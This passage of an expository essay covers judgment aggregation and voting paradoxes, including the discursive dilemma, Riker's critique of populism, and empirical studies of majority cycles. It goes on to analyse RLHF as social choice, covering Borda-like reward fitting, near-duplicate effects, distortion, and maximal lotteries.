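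Members who care more about the group getting the premises right have no such incentive. Public debate might encourage this attitude, though List rightly treats that as speculation, and it might also make liars easier to expose. A better procedure cannot remove the temptation altogether either. Dietrich and List proved that, when a group must judge both premises and a conclusion, no strategy-proof procedure can satisfy universal domain, anonymity and collective rationality while also respecting unanimous judgments.

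The case for voting on premises is strongest when members vote honestly and judge the premises better than the conclusion. List gives the example of people who are each right about each of two premises with probability 0.65, independently. When both premises are true, such a person recognises this with a probability of only 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225. The chance that a group reaches the correct verdict is then as follows:

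| Both premises true | Votes on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 52% | 38% |
| 101 members | over 99% | about 6% |

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that majority voting makes the group more likely than a single judge to be right on each premise, but can make it less likely to be right on the conclusion. When a claim requires several premises, however, voting on the conclusion produces fewer wrongful findings of liability. If there was a contract but no breach, three such judges would wrongly find the defendant liable about 20 per cent of the time by voting on the premises, but only 13 per cent by voting on the conclusion.

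### Voting on the conclusion

Under the conclusion-based procedure, members work out their own answers and vote only on the conclusion. The court finds for the defendant and takes no position on either premise, p or q, so the theorem does not apply.

This procedure is strategy-proof for members who care about the conclusion, because they face a single yes-or-no question. It is also useful when people agree on what to do but not on why. List describes a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. If one third of the members have scientific reasons, one third religious reasons and one third economic reasons, each reason is voted down two to one. Treating those votes as binding would leave the habitat unprotected, even though every member wants to protect it.

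Recording a reason can also reduce support. If the law's stated reason for protecting the habitat were respect for God's creation, some atheist environmentalists might not vote for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls decisions that leave the reasons open "incompletely theorized agreements", and defends their use, particularly by courts.

The drawback is that the group can't explain its decision. The defendant learns that there is no liability but not whether there was a contract, and later courts get little guidance on similar cases.

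Voting on the conclusion can be much more accurate than voting on the reasons when members can tell that something is wrong but not what. In List's example, a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe, which it is only if all three of its components work. Suppose one is faulty. Sixty of 100 engineers correctly judge that there is a fault, but they disagree about where it is, with 20 blaming each component. If the engineers vote on the conclusion, they declare the shuttle unsafe by 60 to 40. If they vote on the components instead, each one passes by 80 to 20, and the agency infers that the shuttle is safe.

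### Taking propositions in order

The budget has no obvious premises or conclusion, because all three decisions are things the legislature might do. The legislature could instead use a sequential priority procedure, in which members take the propositions in a fixed order and vote on each one unless their earlier decisions already settle it. Voting on premises and then inferring the conclusion is a special case of this procedure.

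In the budget, any two decisions settle the third:

| Question left until last | What the first two votes decide | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | raise spending, refuse new taxes | a larger deficit |
| Taxes | raise spending, forbid a larger deficit | new taxes |
| Spending | refuse new taxes, forbid a larger deficit | no new spending |

These are the budgets of Parties 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose whose budget passes, just as the order of votes on a bill can decide the outcome in a majority cycle. The procedure guarantees consistency but can override the majority's judgment on whichever question comes last.

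Members can also manipulate it with their votes. Suppose spending comes first, then taxes, then the deficit. Once the legislature has voted to raise spending, Party 3 can see that refusing new taxes means more borrowing. If it dislikes borrowing more than taxes, it will vote for new taxes, and Party 2's budget will pass.

For factual questions, List suggests deciding first on the propositions that members are best at judging. This makes good use of what they know, but an early mistake can force a later one. If earlier decisions lead to an absurd conclusion, the group may do better to reopen one of them than to accept the conclusion. It then needs a limit on reopening questions, as parliaments have.

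Members could also vote on complete budgets. Each package would be consistent, but members would have to rank the packages, and their rankings can't be inferred from their yes-or-no judgments. List and Pettit show that such rankings may produce a Condorcet winner even when the separate judgments conflict, or a majority cycle when those judgments are consistent.

### Should a group bind itself to its reasons?

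Deliberative democrats want collective decisions to rest on public reasoning. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit argues that they must therefore decide whether to demand consistency of each member or of the group. He favours what he calls the collectivization of reason, under which a group holds itself to the standards that people apply to an individual. If challenged, the group should be able to defend its actions with reasons that it has endorsed and that fit its other commitments.

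This demand is reasonable for a committee with a written brief or a party with a programme, because outsiders deal with such a body over time and need to know what it stands for. A party that promises lower taxes, higher spending and no extra borrowing gives voters nothing to hold it to, even if a majority of its members backed each promise.

But a group that follows its votes on the reasons can reach a conclusion that its members reject. List and Pettit describe employee-owners of a company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy the guard only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

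| | Serious danger | Effective guard | Bearable loss | Give up the pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no, 3–0 |

The premise-based procedure would make them give up a pay rise that all three want to keep. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) himself observes that the deliberative and democratic parts of deliberative democracy often conflict.

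A commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* makes the objection more general, arguing that a different majority supports each premise, so it is misleading to say that "the majority" accepted them all and must accept what follows from them. The commenter adds that voting on premises gives power to whoever chooses the questions. The post's defender replies that some bodies have good reason to vote this way. The trustees of a fund, for example, may vote separately on whether an investment meets the letter and the spirit of their instructions, to show that they considered both.

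The objection is convincing against always giving premises priority, but not against consistency itself. List and Pettit point out that a group can restore consistency by giving up a premise instead of the conclusion. The employees could keep their pay rise and record that the danger is not serious enough, though two of them would disagree with that reason. People also disagree about which propositions are the premises. One employee may be surer that the sacrifice is wrong than of any view about electrocution, and may reasonably revise her view about electrocution to fit.

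List would choose the procedure according to the decision and which mistake would be worse. Suppose three judges agree that a defendant should go to prison, but each thinks he committed a different crime. List would have the court vote on each crime separately, so that nobody goes to prison for a crime that most of the judges think he didn't commit. Now suppose three appeal judges agree that a trial was unfair, but each identifies a different flaw. The judgments have the same structure, but List would have this court vote on the conclusion and order a retrial, because refusing one could leave an unfair conviction in place.

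How consistent a legislature's decisions need to be depends on what they must achieve together. Its members can vote to protect a habitat without agreeing on why, but they can't spend money they have refused to raise or borrow. It is therefore easier to defend requiring a legislature's laws to be compatible than requiring it to vote on the reasons behind them.

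## Whether votes reveal a popular will

William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that nobody is entitled to say, as election winners often do, that the people have spoken. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* gives his definition of populism as the belief that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Riker used "liberalism" to mean any form of democracy that does not treat the will of the people as sacred.

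His argument has five steps:

- Different voting rules, each with a reasonable claim to be fair, can pick different winners from the same preferences.
- Majority preferences can form cycles, which leaders can exploit by controlling the agenda or raising new issues.
- Manipulation of this kind, together with strategic voting, is common, and nobody can tell which results it has affected.
- Nobody can therefore read the result of a vote as what the people want.
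- The purpose of voting is only to let citizens remove officials.

Riker called the results of votes arbitrary. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains that Riker meant a result need not reflect voters' true preferences, because the rule and the agenda also helped to produce it. He did not mean that results were random or unpredictable. According to Mackie, Riker's most thorough critic, Riker's view was close to orthodoxy in political science. List reports that it has since become less widely accepted.

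### Different rules, different winners

The election with 55 voters and five different winners was invented, but real elections can come close to it. Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff in 2009. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, report that the Progressive Bob Kiss won, that the Republican Kurt Wright would have won under plurality, and that the Democrat Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner.

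Dowding distinguishes two claims a populist might make about such a case. The stronger claim, that there is one correct way to combine preferences, has good evidence against it in the disagreement between reasonable rules. The weaker claim is that a group can adopt a reasonable rule in advance and treat whatever it produces as the popular will. Mackie favours the Borda count for this purpose.

Dowding answers with an example adapted from one of Mackie's. Five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception. The business school ranks beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. The organiser then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks these between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank them below beer.

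| Drinks on the list | Theologians' ballots | Borda score of coffee | Borda score of beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | honest | 40 | 25 |
| Ten | honest | 56 | 61 |
| Ten | alcoholic drinks in reverse order | 56 | 45 |

Under the Borda count, coffee wins when the list of drinks is short and beer wins when it is long, although nobody has changed their mind about either drink. The theologians can make coffee win again by lying about which alcoholic drink they dislike most. Most people would sympathise with the theologians under all three sets of ballots, so Dowding concludes that this sympathy can't be explained by the Borda count having found the general will. He would protect the theologians with a special right instead of looking for a better voting rule.

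The example is a convincing argument against the idea that Borda scores measure how much people care. But five of the nine people prefer beer to coffee however long the list is and whichever rule the organiser uses. Similarly, whoever became mayor of Burlington, more voters ranked Montroll above each rival than ranked that rival above him. Calling him the people's choice requires the further judgment that majority comparisons should be the standard, but the comparisons still provide some information about what the voters wanted.

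Serious disagreements between rules also seem fairly uncommon. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined many kinds of real rankings, including sports results. When there was a Condorcet winner, every rule it tested picked that option at least 88 per cent of the time overall. The Borda count did worst on Formula 1 results, at 77 per cent.

### How often majorities cycle

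Riker thought that cycles were the general condition of politics, partly because of McKelvey's theorem on policies that involve two or more issues.

Theorists often estimate the frequency of cycles by assuming that every ranking is equally likely. Three voters who each choose one of the six rankings of x, y and z can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. A cycle occurs if they hold the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, or the rankings xzy, zyx and yxz. The three voters can divide each set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or about 5.6 per cent, contain a cycle. With three options and a very large number of voters, the figure is about 8.8 per cent.

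In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin called equally probable rankings a knife-edge case, because the answer changes completely if the probabilities differ even slightly. When they are equal, each voter is as likely to prefer x to y as y to x, so chance decides every majority, even among millions of voters, and the majorities sometimes form a cycle.

Suppose instead that each of 100,001 voters independently has a 51 per cent chance of preferring x to y, and the same chance of preferring x to z. By the law of large numbers, x is almost certain to win both contests, which would rule out a cycle. Now suppose that the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy each have a probability of 18 per cent, and the other three about 15.3 per cent each. Each voter then has a 51.3 per cent chance of preferring x to y, and the same chance of preferring y to z and z to x, so a cycle is almost certain. In a large electorate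 with any such bias, the probability of a cycle is close to either 0 or 1. We can therefore infer very little about real elections from the figure of 8.8 per cent.

*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) belongs to a large literature that studies random ballots, but only actual ballots can show how often people's preferences cycle. Todd and Volić have analysed some of the largest collections:

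| Source | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012, 2017 and 2022 | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian states and mayors, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free internet service | 22,309 | 5,884 |

Only 16 of the 1,936 contests in the first three rows (less than 1 per cent) lacked a Condorcet winner, and some of those involved ties rather than cycles. The American figures include 28 elections for officers of a psychologists' association.

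Both American cycles were very close. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had swapped them, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) also suggests that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters had been allowed to rank all five candidates.

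The other cycle was in a 2022 Oakland school board election. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The county first declared Resnick the winner because of an error in its counting software, and later corrected the result to Hutchinson.

Twenty-six per cent of the internet polls had no Condorcet winner, which looks much worse for majority rule, but these polls are usually small, and ties are more likely in small groups. The polls that did have a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Ties also explain part of the variation in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, which found a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of its rankings overall but in only 37 per cent of its rankings of cities. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings, at least one city tied with some others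 but lost to none. In the remaining 35 per cent or so, every city lost to at least one other.

Cycles are therefore rare in public elections with a few candidates, and Riker was wrong if he thought they were normal there. The evidence is weaker for legislatures. Ballots show preferences only among the options on them, so a budget that beats every proposal before the house may still lose to one that nobody has drafted. Cycles are also likely when selfish members divide a sum of money.

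### The Powell amendment

Riker coined the word "heresthetics" for the art of winning by changing the options or the issues. His best-known modern example is a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to pay for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a black Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to states that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions against segregated schools. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that the House adopted his amendment by 225 votes to 192. The House then rejected the amended bill.

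In a simplified form of Riker's account, the House had three groups, any two of which made a majority:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | amended bill | bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats | bill | no bill | amended bill |
| Opponents of federal aid, mainly Republicans | no bill | amended bill | bill |

The first and third groups passed the amendment, and the second and third then defeated the amended bill. The first two groups preferred the original bill to no bill, so the amendment led to the defeat of a bill that had majority support.

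These rankings form a cycle. But the opponents of aid may have preferred the original bill to the amended one, and voted for the amendment only to sink the bill. In that case there was no cycle, and strategic voting defeated the original bill, which was the Condorcet winner. *Assuming irrational actors* (2009), a chapter of Mackie's book *Democracy Defended*, points out that Riker first allowed for both possibilities and later dropped the cycle explanation.

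Either version raises the question of why northern Democrats did not save the bill by voting against the amendment. Riker's answer was that their constituents would not have understood a vote against desegregation, even one cast to protect school funding. Mackie replies that when the same issues came up in 1957, the same members did vote strategically against the amendment, which he thinks refutes Riker's later version. The 1957 vote does show that constituents' views were not an absolute barrier, but members may also have learned from the defeat in 1956, or found a strategic vote easier to explain once they could point to that defeat.

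A more basic objection is that the original bill may never have had a majority. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Mackie in 2003 all questioned whether most southern Democrats supported it. If they did not, the bill would have failed even without the amendment. The House never voted on the original bill against the status quo, so the roll calls don't show whether it would have passed.

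Better evidence comes from whip counts, in which party leaders ask members how they intend to vote. C. Lawrence Evans's *Whip Counts* describes an archive of more than 650 of them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* reports that Evans and his colleagues found a count from before the amendment that listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to pass easily. Members can promise their leaders more support than they deliver, but this count is the most direct evidence available about the disputed preferences, and it supports Riker.

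Finocchiaro and Jenkins also looked for similar cases in every recorded House vote from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures on final passage, 26 of which it had first amended by recorded vote. They tested these 26 cases with scores that place members on two dimensions according to their voting records. If an amendment brings in a new issue, it should divide members along different lines from the final vote. Only Powell's amendment clearly passed all the tests. After studying seven less certain cases more closely, they concluded that five amendments in all, including Powell's, probably killed a bill.

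Five cases in half a century is not many. Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that the true number could be higher, because leaders may keep a bill off the floor when they expect such an amendment. The tactic was well known. In 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Powell's Amendments* described it as a familiar game with simple rules, in which conservative Republicans happily backed the amendment because no southerner could then vote for the bill.

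### Manipulation that nobody can detect

Riker argued that undetected manipulation makes every result meaningless, so he did not need many proven cases. In his view, manipulated results don't reflect what voters want, and honest results are no use because nobody can tell them from manipulated ones. Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* objects that this treats a possibility as a fact. Dowding compares Riker's reasoning to that of a man who is unsure what his wife has just said and concludes that he can never be sure what she says. But Dowding thinks Riker's main claim does not depend on this mistake.

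Mackie adds that Riker is inconsistent, because showing that a leader manipulated a vote requires knowing what the voters really wanted, which Riker says is impossible. The Powell dispute supports Mackie, since both sides made progress in working out members' preferences from later votes or whip counts.

Mackie examined the dozen or so historical cases that Riker and his followers had collected, and argued that in each one either the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding considers this the strongest part of Mackie's book. The whip counts suggest that Mackie overstated his argument about the Powell case, but they don't show that manipulation is common.

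Strategic voting by ordinary voters may be more frequent. Dowding guesses that at most 5 to 10 per cent of voters do it. Voters are asked only to choose among the candidates on the ballot, so choosing the best of them is honest. This is a reply to an argument Dowding also considers, that almost everybody votes strategically because the person they would most like to see in office is seldom on the ballot.

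Many results are still easy to interpret when only a few people vote strategically. Suppose a candidate wins under plurality with a lead of 20 percentage points over every rival. If at most 5 per cent of voters misreported their favourite, the candidate would still have led by at least 10 points had everyone voted honestly. Riker's doubt is reasonable when the lead is 2 points, because the same amount of misreporting could have changed the winner.

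### Votes as evidence about the right answer

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied to Riker in 1986 with an epistemic reading of voting, in which votes are judgments about a question that has a right answer. The general will is whatever is best for everyone, and an election provides evidence about it. If two rules give different results, at least one result is wrong, just as at least one of two thermometers is wrong when their readings differ. That is a reason to find out which rule is more reliable, but it doesn't make the question meaningless.

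Riker's own book is open to this reply. Dowding notes that the book first defines the general will as the objectively correct common interest, which citizens can discover by voting on what they think it is. Riker then switches to discussing how preferences are combined and never really attacks his first definition.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports the epistemic reading under its usual assumptions, and List and Goodin extended it to more than two options. Suppose each voter independently has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the best of three policies and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. Most voters are wrong, but in a large electorate the best policy is almost certain to get the most votes.

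Like the jury theorem, the reply doesn't help when people disagree because they want different things, and these are the disputes Riker mainly had in mind.

### Unstable majorities and minorities

Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles can be good for democracy. If the same 51 per cent of voters win every time, the other 49 per cent have little reason to accept the system. When majorities cycle, the losers can hope to win later by offering part of the winning side a better deal. For example, if two of three members split 100 units between themselves, they know that the third can win one of them over, so they have some reason not to treat the third too badly.

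Miller therefore accepts that majorities can be unstable but denies that this is a defect. His argument is plausible when groups are willing to change partners. But instability does not help a minority that no other group will work with, such as black southerners in the decades before 1956. It can also protect minorities that do not deserve protection. On Riker's account of the school bill, it helped the opponents of federal aid.

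### Voting officials out

Riker thought elections could still protect liberty, because officials who fear removal are less likely to be oppressive or inefficient. Mackie (2009) disagrees in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, arguing that if election results are arbitrary, politicians might lose whatever they do, so they have no reason to behave well.

Dowding defends Riker on this point. The threat of losing office works as long as bad officials are more likely to lose than good ones. For example, if corrupt mayors lose 70 per cent of the time and honest ones 40 per cent, a mayor who wants to stay in office has a reason to be honest, even though many honest mayors lose.

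That defence weakens Riker's larger claim. If elections remove corrupt mayors more often than honest ones, their results carry some information about what voters want, so they can't be meaningless. Ingham (2013) argues that Riker's critique favours a republican theory of democracy over Riker's own liberal one. Republicans in this sense, such as Philip Pettit, want citizens to share control of the government so that nobody has unchecked power over them. For that, elections must give citizens more than an occasional chance to dismiss the government.

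Riker was still right to be suspicious of politicians who claim a mandate for everything they do. Voters choose between candidates or parties, each with positions on many issues, and a majority for the whole package does not imply a majority for any part of it. A party that wins with a hundred promises can say that voters preferred it to its main rival, but it would need other evidence, such as a good opinion poll, to say that they wanted any particular one.

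## How AI training aggregates human preferences

Companies that train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask people called annotators to compare answers, then train the model to give the kind of answer that annotators choose. These comparisons are much like votes, and annotators often disagree. Peters's *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* quotes a survey of several studies in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, in 63 to 77 per cent of cases. Training therefore has to combine conflicting preferences, and the standard method resembles the Borda count.

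### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer gives a prompt, such as a user's request, to a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes several responses, and an annotator compares two of them and picks the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and annotators.

The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score. Annotators can compare only a tiny share of the possible responses, so the reward model has to estimate scores for responses that nobody has judged. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

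The reward model usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this formula, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a reward 1 higher than the other's wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one with a reward 3 higher wins about 95 per cent of the time.

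Training fits the rewards by minimizing the total loss over all comparisons. Each comparison adds a loss of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the other. A comparison's loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

Using a single reward makes sense if all annotators share one standard and sometimes apply it carelessly, because disagreement is then only noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators may want different things. In that case, choosing a single reward is a collective decision about whose preferences prevail.

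### Rewards follow Borda scores

Halpern and colleagues' survey includes a theorem that identifies the voting rule as Borda count. The theorem assumes that, for a single prompt, the developer knows what share of annotators prefers each response to each of the others, draws the pairs at random, and can give each response any reward. The rewards that minimise the loss then rank the responses by Borda score, which here is a response's average support against the others.

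Suppose three annotators rank three responses ABC and two rank them BCA:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Only the gaps between rewards matter, so A's reward can be set to 0. Most annotators prefer A to each of its rivals, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest reward.

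The proof starts at the best fit, where no small change in a single reward can lower the loss. If a response won more often than the rewards predict, raising its reward would lower the loss, and if it won less often, reducing its reward would. So each response's average predicted support must equal its average actual support, which is its Borda score. The fitted rewards predict that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A and 82 per cent prefer B to C, which average to 0.7, B's Borda score. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the average predicted support is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo published the main step of this argument in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

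The fit predicts that a majority prefers B to A, but 60 per cent prefer A. If the developer leaves C out, A's score stays at 0.6, B's falls to 0.4, and A gets the higher reward. In any Borda count, removing one option can reverse the order of two others.

There is a case for B, since none of the five annotators rank it last and two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring widely acceptable responses over divisive ones. They also report the usual complaint that this rewards blandness.

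Training on the rewards can make a response with only a slightly higher reward almost the only one the model gives. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty for change. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, B's probability rises to 51 per cent and A's to 38 per cent. If β is 10, B's probability is more than 95 per cent. Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse.

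Developers can change the voting rule without changing the formula. Many take a majority vote on each pair of responses and fit the reward model to the winners alone. The model then ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, and A comes first. Taking majority votes first, which looks like routine data cleaning, therefore determines whether the result matches Borda's answer or Condorcet's.

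### Near-duplicates

Adding extra candidates can change the result of a Borda count. In an election, this matters only when somebody nominates them, but a language model produces them constantly because it tends to repeat the same few answers in slightly different words.

Suppose five annotators rank three responses ABC and two rank them BCA. A leads B by 0.71 to 0.64. The model then happens to write a paraphrase of C that annotators can't tell from the original, so comparisons between the two versions split evenly:

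| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One version of C | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Two versions of C | 0.71 | 0.76 |

B now has the higher reward because everyone prefers B to C and the sample contains more copies of C to compare B with. The result depends on how often the model repeated C, which nobody ranked first.

In 2025, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a fix that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer. If A and B each have a weight of one third and each version of C has one sixth, A comes first again. They prove that adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards if annotators' preferences change smoothly from one response to the next. But someone has to decide what counts as close, and two answers about a drug may differ by one word yet give opposite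 advice.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The theorem about Borda scores assumes that each response can be given any reward, independently of the others. A real reward model has a limited number of adjustable parameters, so improving one response's score changes the scores of others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can therefore violate the Pareto principle, scoring response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A.

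Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Suppose two numbers describe each response, and the reward must be a weighted sum of them. Two thirds of the annotators prefer responses with a high total. The rest care only about the first number and want it low.

| Response | First number | Second number | Majority's score | Minority's score |
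|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-thirds majority ranks A first, B second and C third, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Each comparison therefore splits two to one, and the best rewards are equally spaced, with A as far above B as B is above C. The only weighted sum that produces this spacing gives positive weight to the first number and zero weight to the second.

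We now add a copy of each response. The copy of C differs very slightly from the original: its first number is −0.01 and its second is 0.02. Its total is 0.01, so the majority prefers it to C. Its first number is lower, so the minority prefers it too. But the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on the first number, so it ranks the copy below C. The fit gets this comparison wrong because the difference is tiny, and the larger and more numerous differences dominate the loss.

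Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists even when the reward model is more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

Changing the data worked better. When rewards are weighted sums and at least two voters want different things, the Pareto principle holds if the differences between the compared options are spread evenly across all directions and have the same length. An even spread is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling, but may have to reweight the comparisons or collect more of them to cover all directions.

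Even this ideal data can produce a reward that contradicts a consistent set of majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51 per cent of voters want one direction and 49 per cent want another, strict majority rule jumps from one to the other when 2 per cent change sides. A compromise between the two may be better.

These counterexamples show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous, so the Pareto principle matters more in the case Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind, where the voters are a few written principles. For example, if a developer's only principles are helpfulness and avoiding toxicity, a reward model that prefers the less helpful and more toxic of two responses violates both.

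### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons show which response people prefer but not how much better off it would make them. Suppose 60 per cent of comparisons favour A over B. At least two populations of annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would produce this result:

| | Who prefers A | Who prefers B | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | everyone, by 0.41 | nobody | 0.41 |
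| Second population | 80%, by 1.10 | 20%, by 6 | −0.32 |

A utilitarian would choose A for the first population and B for the second. The data can't distinguish the two populations, because someone who prefers B by 6 already chooses it almost every time, and a stronger preference would barely change their choices.

Researchers use a rule's distortion to measure how much welfare people can lose when their utilities aren't fully known. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the rule picks, calculated with the utilities that make this ratio largest while still fitting the data. A distortion of 10 means that people may get only a tenth of the average utility they could have had.

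In 2025, Paul Gölz and colleagues calculated the distortion of RLHF. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator chooses y over z with probability σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z)). η measures how reliably annotators choose the response they like more. When the two utilities differ by 1, the maximum, annotators choose the one they like more 73 per cent of the time if η is 1 and over 99 per cent of the time if η is 5.

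For large η, no rule that sees one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. A policy that always gives the response with the highest reward has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most some multiple of η². If η is 20, the best possible guarantee is about 10, while this policy's worst case is at least about 20. Reliable annotators make distortion worse because wavering between two responses shows that an annotator doesn't much mind which they get, and perfectly consistent annotators choose the same way whether their preference is weak or strong.

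Asking annotators for slightly more information helps a great deal. Suppose one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the annotators 3 and the other half 1. The average utility is the same, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish people who are all indifferent from people who are evenly split between strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. The time an annotator takes to answer may also indicate how strong the preference is.

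### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Suppose nine annotators rank three responses, four as xyz, three as yzx and two as zxy. Majorities prefer x to y by 6 to 3, y to z by 7 to 2, and z to x by 5 to 4. A single reward cannot represent a majority cycle like this, because numbers always form a ranking. One alternative is to choose a lottery over responses.

A maximal lottery chooses a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other response or lottery beats it on average, counting the size of each majority. Here it gives x a probability of 5/9, y 1/9 and z 3/9. Against x, the lottery loses by 3 votes when it draws y and wins by 1 vote when it draws z. Since z is three times as likely as y, the losses and wins cancel out on average, as they also do against y and z. If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always selects it, so in the example with five annotators it would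 pick A whether or not C was on the list.

Munos and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024 and called it Nash learning from human feedback. They use the comparisons to predict how often one model's responses would beat another's, without a reward model. They then seek the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival, usually by training the model against versions of itself. For one prompt with a short list of responses and no penalty for changing the starting model, this policy is the maximal lottery.

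Gölz and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries achieve a distortion of about η/2, the best possible guarantee. Nash learning keeps this advantage when training penalizes change from the original model, provided it is compared with policies that move equally far from that model. Exact copies of a response do no harm, but near-copies can still affect the lottery.

The drawback is that users who ask the same question may get different answers. This is tolerable when annotators disagree about tone or style, but much less so when they disagree about whether two medicines are safe to take together.

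### When the same people always win

Maximal lotteries mix responses only when majorities cycle, so they don't help a permanent minority. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. Peters points out that if each prompt is voted on separately, the majority wins every time and the model never uses emojis. He suggests tracking each annotator's votes across prompts and giving more weight to those who have often lost. In his example, the model would then use emojis on about 40 per cent of prompts.

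One such method is Phragmén's rule, which the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén devised for parliamentary elections in the 1890s. If the same 30 per cent of voters approve a common option in every round, the rule guarantees them an option they approve in at least 30 per cent of the rounds. To use it, developers would have to record who made each comparison, and training might still lose the proportional balance when it fits a single reward. The rule is also poorly suited to questions of fact, because it would give a mistaken minority a proportional share of the answers.

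Paid annotators may have little reason to lie about their preferences, but people who will live with a system's decisions could gain by exaggerating. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies strategy-proof ways of combining preferences over the choices a model will face, meaning ways that give no one a reason to misreport. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. Strategy-proof methods include random dictatorship, in which one person picked at random decides, and a separate vote on each choice that counts only which side each person is on, not how strongly they feel.

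Separate votes make exaggeration useless but, like dividing a motion, can defeat a package that most people want. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group can lose. These limits resemble a constitution's protection of minorities from the legislature, and somebody must likewise set them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

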